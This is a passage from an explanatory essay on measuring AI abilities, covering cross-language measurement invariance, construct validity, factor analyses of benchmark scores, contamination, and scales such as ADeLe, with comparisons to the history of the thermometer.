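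Models might find every question harder in Swahili because they know less Swahili. To correct for this, Dhar and colleagues put the languages on a common difficulty scale, using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least. After this correction, 48% of the mathematics problems they tested and 32% of the knowledge questions were still significantly easier or harder than in English. For a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance of success, the shift on a typical question in this group changed that chance by about 38 percentage points.

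These shifts break measurement invariance, which requires models of equal ability to have the same chance of answering a question correctly in any language. Some shifts probably come from bad translations, which better translators could fix. Others may come from uneven proficiency in a language, such as when a model can interpret the Telugu word for "twice" but not the one for "remainder". In that case the questions would also be measuring a second ability, and the first would still be the same kind of ability in every language.

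The questions' discrimination was even less consistent across languages than their difficulty. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the mathematics problems scored 0.19 for discrimination and 0.53 for difficulty. Discrimination determines how a gap in ability turns into a gap in scores, so the same improvement in ability could look large in English and small in Telugu.

The order of the models was much more stable. Dhar and colleagues used results in one language to assemble half-length mathematics tests. In another language, these tests ranked models in almost the same order as the full test, with a typical correlation of 0.95.

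### Human tests and AI test-takers

Companies and researchers have given language models IQ tests, bar exams and personality questionnaires. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) argue that people should stop using such tests to claim that AI has human traits. A model may get a score on a test without having the trait that the test measures in humans.

A personality test designed for people may not measure the same trait in a model, for two reasons. Test-makers check how the answers relate to a trait in a particular group of people, and that relationship may not hold outside the group. The trait itself may also be a poor description of a model. "Conscientiousness" is useful for describing people because certain human habits tend to go together, and a model's habits may go together in quite different ways.

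Sühr and colleagues test this with a personality questionnaire statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only 6% of the variation.

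The 470 people differed from one another, but the 100 runs all came from the same model, which weakens the comparison. Differences between the runs could be mostly noise, and one person who took the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) avoids this problem by having each model simulate many different people. When the models were given only the people's demographic details, between 16 and 22 of the 44 statements had significantly different loadings in any two models, so the questionnaire doesn't work the same way even across models.

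Rewording has little effect on people's personality scores. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), agreement between the original and reworded versions was between 0.88 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Models tend to agree with a statement and then with its opposite, according to research reviewed in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). Their answers can pass the usual consistency check even when they don't show the five traits the test is designed to measure.

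But personality questionnaires, unlike ability tests, have no right answers. A model that solves an equation has solved it, whatever internal process it used. For ability tests, a more relevant question is whether the same questions are hard for people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that this varies widely between subjects and tests.

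On Kelly and colleagues' questions, the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and step-by-step ones (76%), while models scored 83% on vision and 98% on the mathematical ones. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Choosing questions that models get wrong may have exaggerated this pattern. But if one question is harder than another for people and easier for models, no single set of difficulties can fit both groups, and single cancellation fails. A scale that covered people and models would therefore need at least two abilities, though a scale for models alone might not.

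Because AI models and people have different patterns of ability, a human test is also a misleading guide to a model's other skills. A person who passes a bar exam usually knows not to cite a case that doesn't exist, but an AI model that passes may still cite one. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that AI had made up.

The strongest reply to them gives up the hidden trait altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest scoring a model by how well it performs across a wide range of tasks:

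generality = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the model's performance on task t and Q is the mix of tasks. On this view, a law exam is a sample of legal questions, and a good score means that the model can answer questions of that sort. Nobody has to believe in a robot's pulse to count the boxes it has moved.

I think that answers the objection to using the questions, but it comes at a price.

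The score measures an amount of the work in Q rather than ability, as an index weighted for one field of work does. The same paper argues that an average isn't enough, because one model might fail only the easiest tasks and another only the hardest. It therefore looks at how performance falls as tasks get harder. That requires an order of difficulty that holds for every test-taker, but the order isn't always the same for people and models.

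Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues that benchmarks can guide progress without measuring a trait, because rankings of models often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test from scratch. Sühr and colleagues agree, but point out that the accuracy figures change and that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Hardt's argument therefore supports using benchmarks to rank models, but not to measure how far apart they are.

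### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, would expect different tasks to be hard for people and for AI models. They reject what they call the linear model, which places all minds, at least roughly, on a single line from less to more intelligent.

One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and intelligence in this sense is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A system can be excellent at achieving some goals and hopeless at others. Because there are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them, any overall score would be what Georgescu-Roegen called a pseudo measure.

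AI is "strange" in the sense that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from people's. An absurd mistake therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high IQ test score also doesn't show that a model has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out a complete ranking that doesn't depend on the weights. An interval scale of general intelligence would need such a ranking, so the argument rules that out too. A system that does better at everything still comes out ahead under any weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a comparison of roughly this sort when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

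Separate abilities can each be measured on an interval scale, even if combining them into a single ranking loses information. Similarly, describing a position on the Earth's surface takes both latitude and longitude, and each is measured in equal degrees.

A large number of goals doesn't imply a large number of dimensions, so the case against a single dimension is weaker than it first appears. A town has a different distance from each of a million landmarks, but its latitude and longitude determine all those distances. Performance on a million tasks might likewise depend on three abilities, or on one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a great deal only to the extent that the correlations between dimensions are weak. The strength of those correlations is an empirical question.

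Several dimensions can also combine in a way that isn't arbitrary. A box has a length, a width and a height, but its volume is on a ratio scale because the amount of water it holds determines how to combine them. Nobody has yet found anything that determines how to combine the dimensions of intelligence, so the objection about weights stands for now.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make the stronger claim that there is no non-arbitrary way even to count the dimensions. If every new setting called for a new ability, intelligence would change in kind with context, and no interval scale could cover all those settings. But the claim rests on how many ways there are to divide up tasks, not on how performance varies. A direct test would estimate a fixed set of abilities from models' results in some settings and use them to predict results in others, with enough repeated tries to allow for noise.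 Kelly and colleagues' question families could be used for a small version of this test. An analyst could estimate each model's abilities from three questions in every family, estimate the fourth question's difficulty from other models' answers, and then check whether the prediction errors on the fourth question are larger than chance would explain.

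## From a benchmark score to a claim about general ability

A score of 70% on a set of mathematics problems shows that a model can solve most of those problems. Saying that the model reasons well is a claim about a construct, in this case reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Psychologists worked out what that evidence should look like decades before AI researchers needed it.

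### How psychologists validate a test

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) begins with tests that can be validated without assuming a hidden attribute. An employer who uses a wooden-block test to hire workers needs predictive evidence, which shows that the scores predict job performance. A teacher who sets a spelling test needs content evidence, which shows that the words are a fair sample of those the pupils should know. Construct validation becomes necessary when no single outcome and no list of tasks fully defines the attribute.

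In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a questionnaire have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also rise with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45), but have almost no correlation with career aims. Psychologists now call agreement with other measures of the same construct convergent evidence, and a lack of agreement with measures of different constructs discriminant evidence. Here, the discriminant evidence makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

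In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick treated validity as a single concept and argued that it is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. For example, difficult wording makes a science exam too hard for poor readers, and a sight-reading test is too easy for a musician who already knows the piece.

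### Why a ranking needs weaker evidence

A loose link between score and ability may be good enough to rank models but not to measure the gaps between them. Suppose three models have true abilities of 50, 60 and 70, in units shown to be equal. A benchmark adds a bonus for familiarity with its answer format, which is zero for the weakest model, four points for the middle one and two for the strongest. The scores are then 50, 64 and 72. The order is right, and a model would outscore the next strongest only if its bonus were more than ten points larger. But the gaps between the scores are 14 and 8 points, while the true gaps are both 10.

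If s is the score, a the ability and z the bonus, then

(s₃ − s₂) − (s₂ − s₁) = [(a₃ − a₂) − (a₂ − a₁)] + (z₃ − 2z₂ + z₁)

The bonus affects the comparison of gaps unless it also changes in equal steps. In this example, it contributes 2 − 8 + 0 = −6.

Correlations are poor at detecting such errors. The three scores correlate at 0.99 with the true abilities, far higher than in most validity studies, yet one upgrade looks nearly twice as large as the other.

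An interval claim therefore needs something close to a law. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the thermometer came to have one. People first noticed that a column of mercury rose when things felt hotter. They then found that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and that gas pressure had a nearly linear relation to the reading. Eventually, the kinetic theory of heat explained why. Agreement with touch supports only the order of temperatures, because a thermometer with unevenly stretched markings would agree with touch just as well. But those markings would turn the relation with gas pressure into a curve, and physicists measure pressure independently, as force per unit area.

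Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' judgements, and later trusted it over the teachers. The thermometer's early history was similar, but intelligence testing has never had an equivalent of the gas thermometer.

### What reviewers found in AI benchmarks

In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised "general" AI benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but finds only rooms for a few arbitrary categories and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that influential benchmarks of the time, such as ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language, were also limited collections that could not represent general ability. They objected to inferring general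 ability from a limited sample of tasks, so better scores don't answer their objection, even though models have improved enormously since then.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark designers justify that inference. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and had 29 experts select the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its designers claimed.

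About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12% relied entirely on material that was easy to obtain. Such material can have hidden peculiarities. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict performance with larger numbers.

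Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether one model outscored another by chance, let alone whether one gap between scores is larger than another.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stopped at 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it describes academic practice better than it describes the newest commercial tests.

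*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, offers a framework in which researchers start from a claim and then work out what evidence would support it. To claim that a model can solve problems like those on a mathematics exam, they mainly need a fair sample of such problems, but to claim that it can reason, they need evidence from well beyond mathematics. This sensible approach also applies to claims about intervals.

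### Whether reasoning and knowledge come apart

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran convergent and discriminant checks on 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If the benchmarks do measure those concepts, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

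Apart from summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities agreed about as well as benchmarks for the same one. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues then hid a fifth of the individual answers and tried to predict which were correct, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They judged the predictions by the chance that a correct answer got a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one.

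| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement from using separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One on refusing harmful requests, one on wrongly refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

The last row shows that the method can detect a difference between constructs. It found no such difference between reasoning and knowledge.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. In Messick's terms, part of what these benchmarks measure is irrelevant to the construct.

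Some benchmarks may not measure what they are named for. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because of careless reasoning. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

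A correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores does not establish that they are the same ability in AI models. Among children aged four to 14, for example, vocabulary is strongly correlated with shoe size because both increase with age. The open models in this study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general tendency. Their main comparisons also used only rankings, so they provide no evidence about intervals.

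### The common factor and model size

AI benchmarks produce a common factor much as human mental tests produce g. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares a new analysis with earlier ones by Burnell and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac. The last column of the table is based on the logarithm of the number of parameters.

| Analysis | Models | Variance due to the largest factor | Share of that factor explained by model size |
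|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% | 49% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% | 25% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 72% | 47% |

The figures in the third column are not strictly comparable, because Kearns, like Burnell and colleagues, counted only the variance that the tasks share. Ruan and colleagues, using a related method on 77 models and seven benchmarks, found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variance. They treated a model's capabilities as rising linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Each model family had its own line, so two models trained with equal computing power could still differ in capability.

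Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for model size, and that earlier researchers mistook a design choice for an ability. Cronbach and Meehl had a similar worry about children's intelligence tests. Scores on a question should rise with age, but they thought a question that correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect.

However, model size explains only a modest part of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. An ability can also be real even if it is correlated with size. Older children really do reason better than younger ones, and the same may be true of larger models compared with smaller ones.

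To separate size from ability, Kearns built a model in which size influences several capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

converted score = weighted sum of capabilities + error

The weight w differs between capabilities, and the error absorbs the peculiarities of each task. The scores come from 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns converted them to a form of log-odds that allows for guessing:

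ln[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

where B is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing. On a task with two options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for twice as much as a rise from 75% to 80%.

With the original percentages and no size term, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and the next for 16%. With the converted scores and the size term, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that accounting for size showed the dominant factor to be an illusion.

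But Kearns also analysed the converted scores without the size term, and the three largest factors came to 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion alone had broken up the dominant factor. The conversion changes the distances between the models' scores on each task but keeps the models in the same order. Whether AI models appear to have one dominant ability or several large ones can therefore depend on the choice of scale, and anyone who cites a dominant factor as evidence of general ability has already made an assumption about the intervals between scores. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the choice between sets of factors depends partly on the analyst's "predilections".

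The 4,395 models are also a weaker sample than the same number of unrelated models would be, because they come from a public leaderboard where many entries are closely related. Ilić and Gignac reduced an earlier version of that leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

### The case for nomological networks

A theory might settle what a test measures if correlations and factors can't. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observable things. Physicists use completely different methods to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, but they call both temperature because the same theory covers both.

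Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should design a nomological network before a benchmark. For reasoning, he would start with an established theory of human abilities that divides reasoning into narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether scores correlate as expected across many models. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the theory must be wrong, and no rule determines which, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

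Freiesleben prefers this account of validity to two others. Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. That is hard to establish for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick judges validity by whether the evidence justifies each interpretation and use of a score, but Freiesleben thinks this offers too little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

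The obvious objection is that a network requires more theory than anyone has. Borsboom and colleagues doubt that more than a few psychological terms, if any, can be clearly identified by their place in a network. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to specify one, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. AI is a much younger subject, so it seems optimistic to expect its researchers to succeed.

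Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychological laws were vague. They thought that an incomplete network of laws still gave a construct some meaning, and that psychologists would learn exactly what anxiety is only by discovering the laws that involve it. Freiesleben adds that AI researchers have a practical advantage, because running one model on a hundred benchmarks is much easier than persuading one person to take a hundred tests. This would provide more correlations but not a theory of why they hold, and a theory developed for people may not fit AI models. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can be very good at reasoning tasks while having poor working memory.

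The objection is too demanding when applied to rankings. A sparse network can support a cautious claim that one model reasons better than another, much as a few consistent facts can support the claim that one student is more anxious than another. The objection is much stronger when applied to intervals. The links in Freiesleben's example specify only whether two abilities should rise together or be unrelated, and a rank correlation stays the same under any stretching of the scores that preserves their order. Even a complete network of such links would not establish how large a difference in ability a given difference in scores represents. To establish that, some links would have to specify the shape of a relationship, as the relation between mercury and gas pressure does.

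### Contamination and faulty tests

A benchmark can also lose validity after its release if models see its questions or answers in training, which is called contamination. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its designers wrote from scratch. Models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, so contamination has probably raised their scores on the original set.

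In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and automatic tests check the results. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

To see how these faults affect intervals, suppose a benchmark has 100 programming problems and three successive models can solve the easiest 60, 75 and 90 of them.

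| What is wrong with the benchmark | Scores | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60, 75, 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Every fifth problem has a test that rejects correct solutions | 48, 60, 72 | 12 | 12 |
| The hardest 20 problems have such tests | 60, 75, 80 | 15 | 5 |
| The same 20 tests, but the newest model has memorised the exact solutions they accept | 60, 75, 100 | 15 | 25 |

The order is correct in every row. Faulty tests spread evenly over the problems make each point stand for more ability, but they keep the gaps equal. Faulty tests on the hard problems make progress seem to slow down, and memorised solutions make it seem to speed up. As the last row shows, a very high score on a faulty benchmark can be a bad sign, because some tests may accept only a solution the model has seen before.

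Testers can reduce these problems by keeping some questions secret and checking tests against several correct solutions. They need to repeat this for every generation of models, because contamination can affect a new model more than an old one.

### Predicting results on new tasks

The best defence of benchmark scores is that they may predict how well models do on new tasks. If they do, people can use them as the employer uses the block test, without having to name a construct.

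Ruan and colleagues summarised each model's results on seven benchmarks in three numbers. They then used data from weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on other, more complex tasks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on the models' size or training compute.

Kearns tried something similar with the 19 sets of puzzles, treating each set in turn as the new task. Kearns used the other 18 sets to estimate the models' capabilities, fitted a linear relation between those capabilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the new task, and extended it to predict the top 20%.

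| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Other scores, by Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.47 |
| Other scores, by Kearns's model | 1.16 |

Both methods based on other scores did much better than size alone, so the scores contain useful information about new tasks. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

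Accurate predictions usually provide little evidence about a scale's intervals, as with chess ratings. Kearns's test provides more because it extends a straight line beyond the scores used to fit it. The predictions would have been poor if equal steps in the estimated capabilities had very different effects among strong models than among weak ones. Their success is some evidence that one way of stretching the scores works reasonably well across all 19 tasks, whereas Joan Robinson's efficiency units did not work across jobs. But the tasks are all multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, and Kearns did not test whether another curve would have predicted the top scores better.

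Puzzle scores may be worse at predicting performance on practical work. *On the Measure of a Model*, by Dhar and colleagues, compares models' scores on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models with higher puzzle scores were not always preferred, and they did not reliably do well at question answering, extracting information or coding. The comparison covers only a few models, and people may prefer an answer for its style, so it is weak evidence against using test scores to predict performance in general. It does suggest that an office choosing a model for its paperwork should test the candidates on a sample of that paperwork.

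## Attempts to build ability scales with a fixed meaning

The size of a point on most AI indices can change when testers replace the benchmarks or add new models. A few researchers have tried to build scales whose levels mean the same thing for any test or model. Temperature is an encouraging precedent, because people could once only rank temperatures and can now measure them.

### How thermometers came to agree

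The philosopher Hasok Chang traces that change in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers chose their own reference points, including the melting of butter and the warmth of the human body, before settling on freezing and boiling water. But the temperature of boiling water varied by a degree or so with the vessel, so in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above it.

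Two fixed points determine a scale's start and the average size of its unit, but not how to divide the space between them. Suppose three thermometers contain mercury, alcohol and water respectively. Each reads 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, with evenly spaced markings in between. In the same five baths, they would read roughly as follows.

| Liquid | Bath 1 | Bath 2 | Bath 3 | Bath 4 | Bath 5 |
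|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

The mercury thermometer shows equal rises from bath 2 to bath 3 and from bath 3 to bath 4, but the water thermometer shows the second rise as about one and a half times as large as the first.

Nobody could find out which liquid expanded evenly by plotting its expansion against temperature, because that required a thermometer already known to be right. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, reasoning that a true thermometer should read halfway between the two temperatures in the mixture. Mercury thermometers came closest. But the test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which is hard to establish without a way to tell whether degrees are equal.

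In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. Regnault could therefore reject mercury for precise work without knowing any true temperature, but the agreement among air thermometers did not prove that each degree on their scale marked an equal change in temperature.

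William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, removed the dependence on any particular substance by defining temperature through an ideal heat engine, whose efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. He proposed two such scales, and the 1848 scale is the logarithm of the 1854 scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The temperature halfway between water's freezing and boiling points is 50°C on the later scale but about 46°C on the earlier one. Thomson kept the later scale, which nearly matched the air thermometer. So even in physics, the theory left a choice between a quantity and its logarithm, much like the choice between chess ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths. The theory did provide a small set of laws that hold for every substance and take a simpler form on one scale than on the other.

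AI measurement has fixed points, such as the two models that Epoch AI sets at 130 and 150, but no equivalent of Thomson's engine. Testers could make Regnault's kind of comparison, but they rarely build the same instrument twice. When METR enlarged its task suite, the gap between the same two models grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, the kind of disagreement that led Regnault to reject mercury.

### Rating what a question demands

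Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start by rating the questions instead of the models. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a written description and three example questions for every level. ADeLe separately records how hard it is to guess the answer.

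GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each rating, it read the question and the description of a scale, reasoned step by step and gave a level. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples and discussed the ones they disagreed on. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. This was slightly higher than the researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion, which averaged 0.83.

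One of the questions is a medical problem about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o gave it these levels:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness |
| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, length |
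| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows |
| 0 | Abstraction, social understanding, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

A model then answers the question, and two other language models compare its answer with the correct one. The result counts only towards the model's applied-science score, at level 5. Zhou and colleagues leave it out of the natural-science score because a model could fail the question for lack of medical knowledge alone. They use a question for a scale only if its demands on the other scales are no higher.

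For each scale, they plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which its chance of success is 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weights model from Meta, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. Unlike a score on Epoch's index, the ability score also doesn't depend on how any other model performed.

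Zhou and colleagues tested whether the demand levels predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on the demand levels. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with a random forest that used word embeddings, numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question the tested model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50.

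| Method | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Random forest with word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand levels helped most with the least familiar material. On new benchmarks, the chances predicted from the demand levels were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

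This is good evidence that the levels are in the right order. In the supplement to the version *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues also tested each demand using only the questions in which it was at least as high as every other demand. As the level rose, success became less likely on 17 of the 18 scales, the exception being spatial reasoning.

The evidence that a level means the same thing on every benchmark is more mixed. Accuracy, in the table's sense, fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of o1's drop to a shortage of very hard questions, which is plausible because o1 answered 84% of the set correctly. But o1 dates from December 2024, so newer models would need even harder questions. Part of the predictive success also has little to do with ability.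 A random forest given only how unusual, long and guessable each question was scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

### Equal steps by definition

Zhou and colleagues intend their levels to be more than a ranking and call them ratio scales. They conclude that ability gains taper off between the second-largest and largest models in two families. This conclusion compares the sizes of gains, so it depends on the levels being evenly spaced.

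The spacing of the levels comes from a rule of thumb. For knowledge, the levels correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues noticed from education statistics that each level seemed to cut the number of people who could answer by a factor of about ten, and they extended this rule to every other scale. For a level 1 question, there is a 95% chance that at least one person in a random sample of 10 would answer correctly. The sample needed for the same chance rises to 100 people at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5, where only about three people in 100,000 would succeed. They did not check this by giving the questions to samples of people.

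The steps are therefore equal by definition, but whether the assigned levels fit that definition depends on the written descriptions and GPT-4o's judgement. The definition also cannot be applied at level 10, which would require a sample of ten billion people, more than are alive.

They also want a level 6 question to demand twice as much as a level 3 question, and suggest that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success. But on the logistic curve they fit, equal steps in level subtract equal amounts from the log-odds, which is an interval property. For a model with an ability of 4.3 and a curve with a slope of 1, the log-odds fall from 2.3 at level 2 to 0.3 at level 4, whereas halving would give 1.15.

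The predictions do not show that the steps between levels are equal either. A decision tree tests only whether a level is above some threshold. If the levels were squared, to 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the trees could make the same predictions with new thresholds. The random forest's success therefore depends on the order of the levels, not on the distances between them.

The supplement includes a more relevant test. Logistic regression multiplies each level by a weight and adds up the results, so each step on a given scale changes the log-odds by the same amount. It scored 0.80 on familiar tasks, 0.78 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. These scores are slightly worse than the random forest's, but the score on new benchmarks is still better than the fine-tuned language model's. On new benchmarks, logistic regression and the random forest both scored 0.78 for GPT-3.5, but logistic regression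 did much worse for o1, with 0.61 against 0.71.

So a regression that treats the steps as equal predicts slightly worse for some older models and considerably worse for a stronger one. Uneven steps may not be the cause, because logistic regression also cannot represent combinations of demands, such as a long question that is hard only because it is also unusual. Fitting a separate distance between each pair of neighbouring levels would be a more informative test. If that hardly improved predictions on new benchmarks, there would be some evidence that the levels are equally spaced in log-odds.

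### Anchoring levels to the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, looked for human data to test the tenfold rule. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B, the base, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

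No test has been given to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used five sources with narrower samples. Two are the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. The third, ICAR, is a free set of reasoning tests that people take mostly online. The fourth, the UK Biobank, tested about 168,000 middle-aged and older British adults. In the fifth, 189 people in Britain and the United States answered 401 questions.

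They then asked language models to extrapolate from the people who took a test to the world population. For example, one PISA question gives a formula relating the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds who took it succeeded. They described these students to the models and asked what share of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting. An answer of 10% would put the question at level 1.

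Nobody knows the true worldwide figures, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on an easier problem. They gave the language models the success rate of a subgroup on a question, such as younger people or one country's students, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for using the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and the best model's estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true rates. Using each country's own rates without adjustment gave a similar average error, 13 points, and a higher correlation, 0.83.

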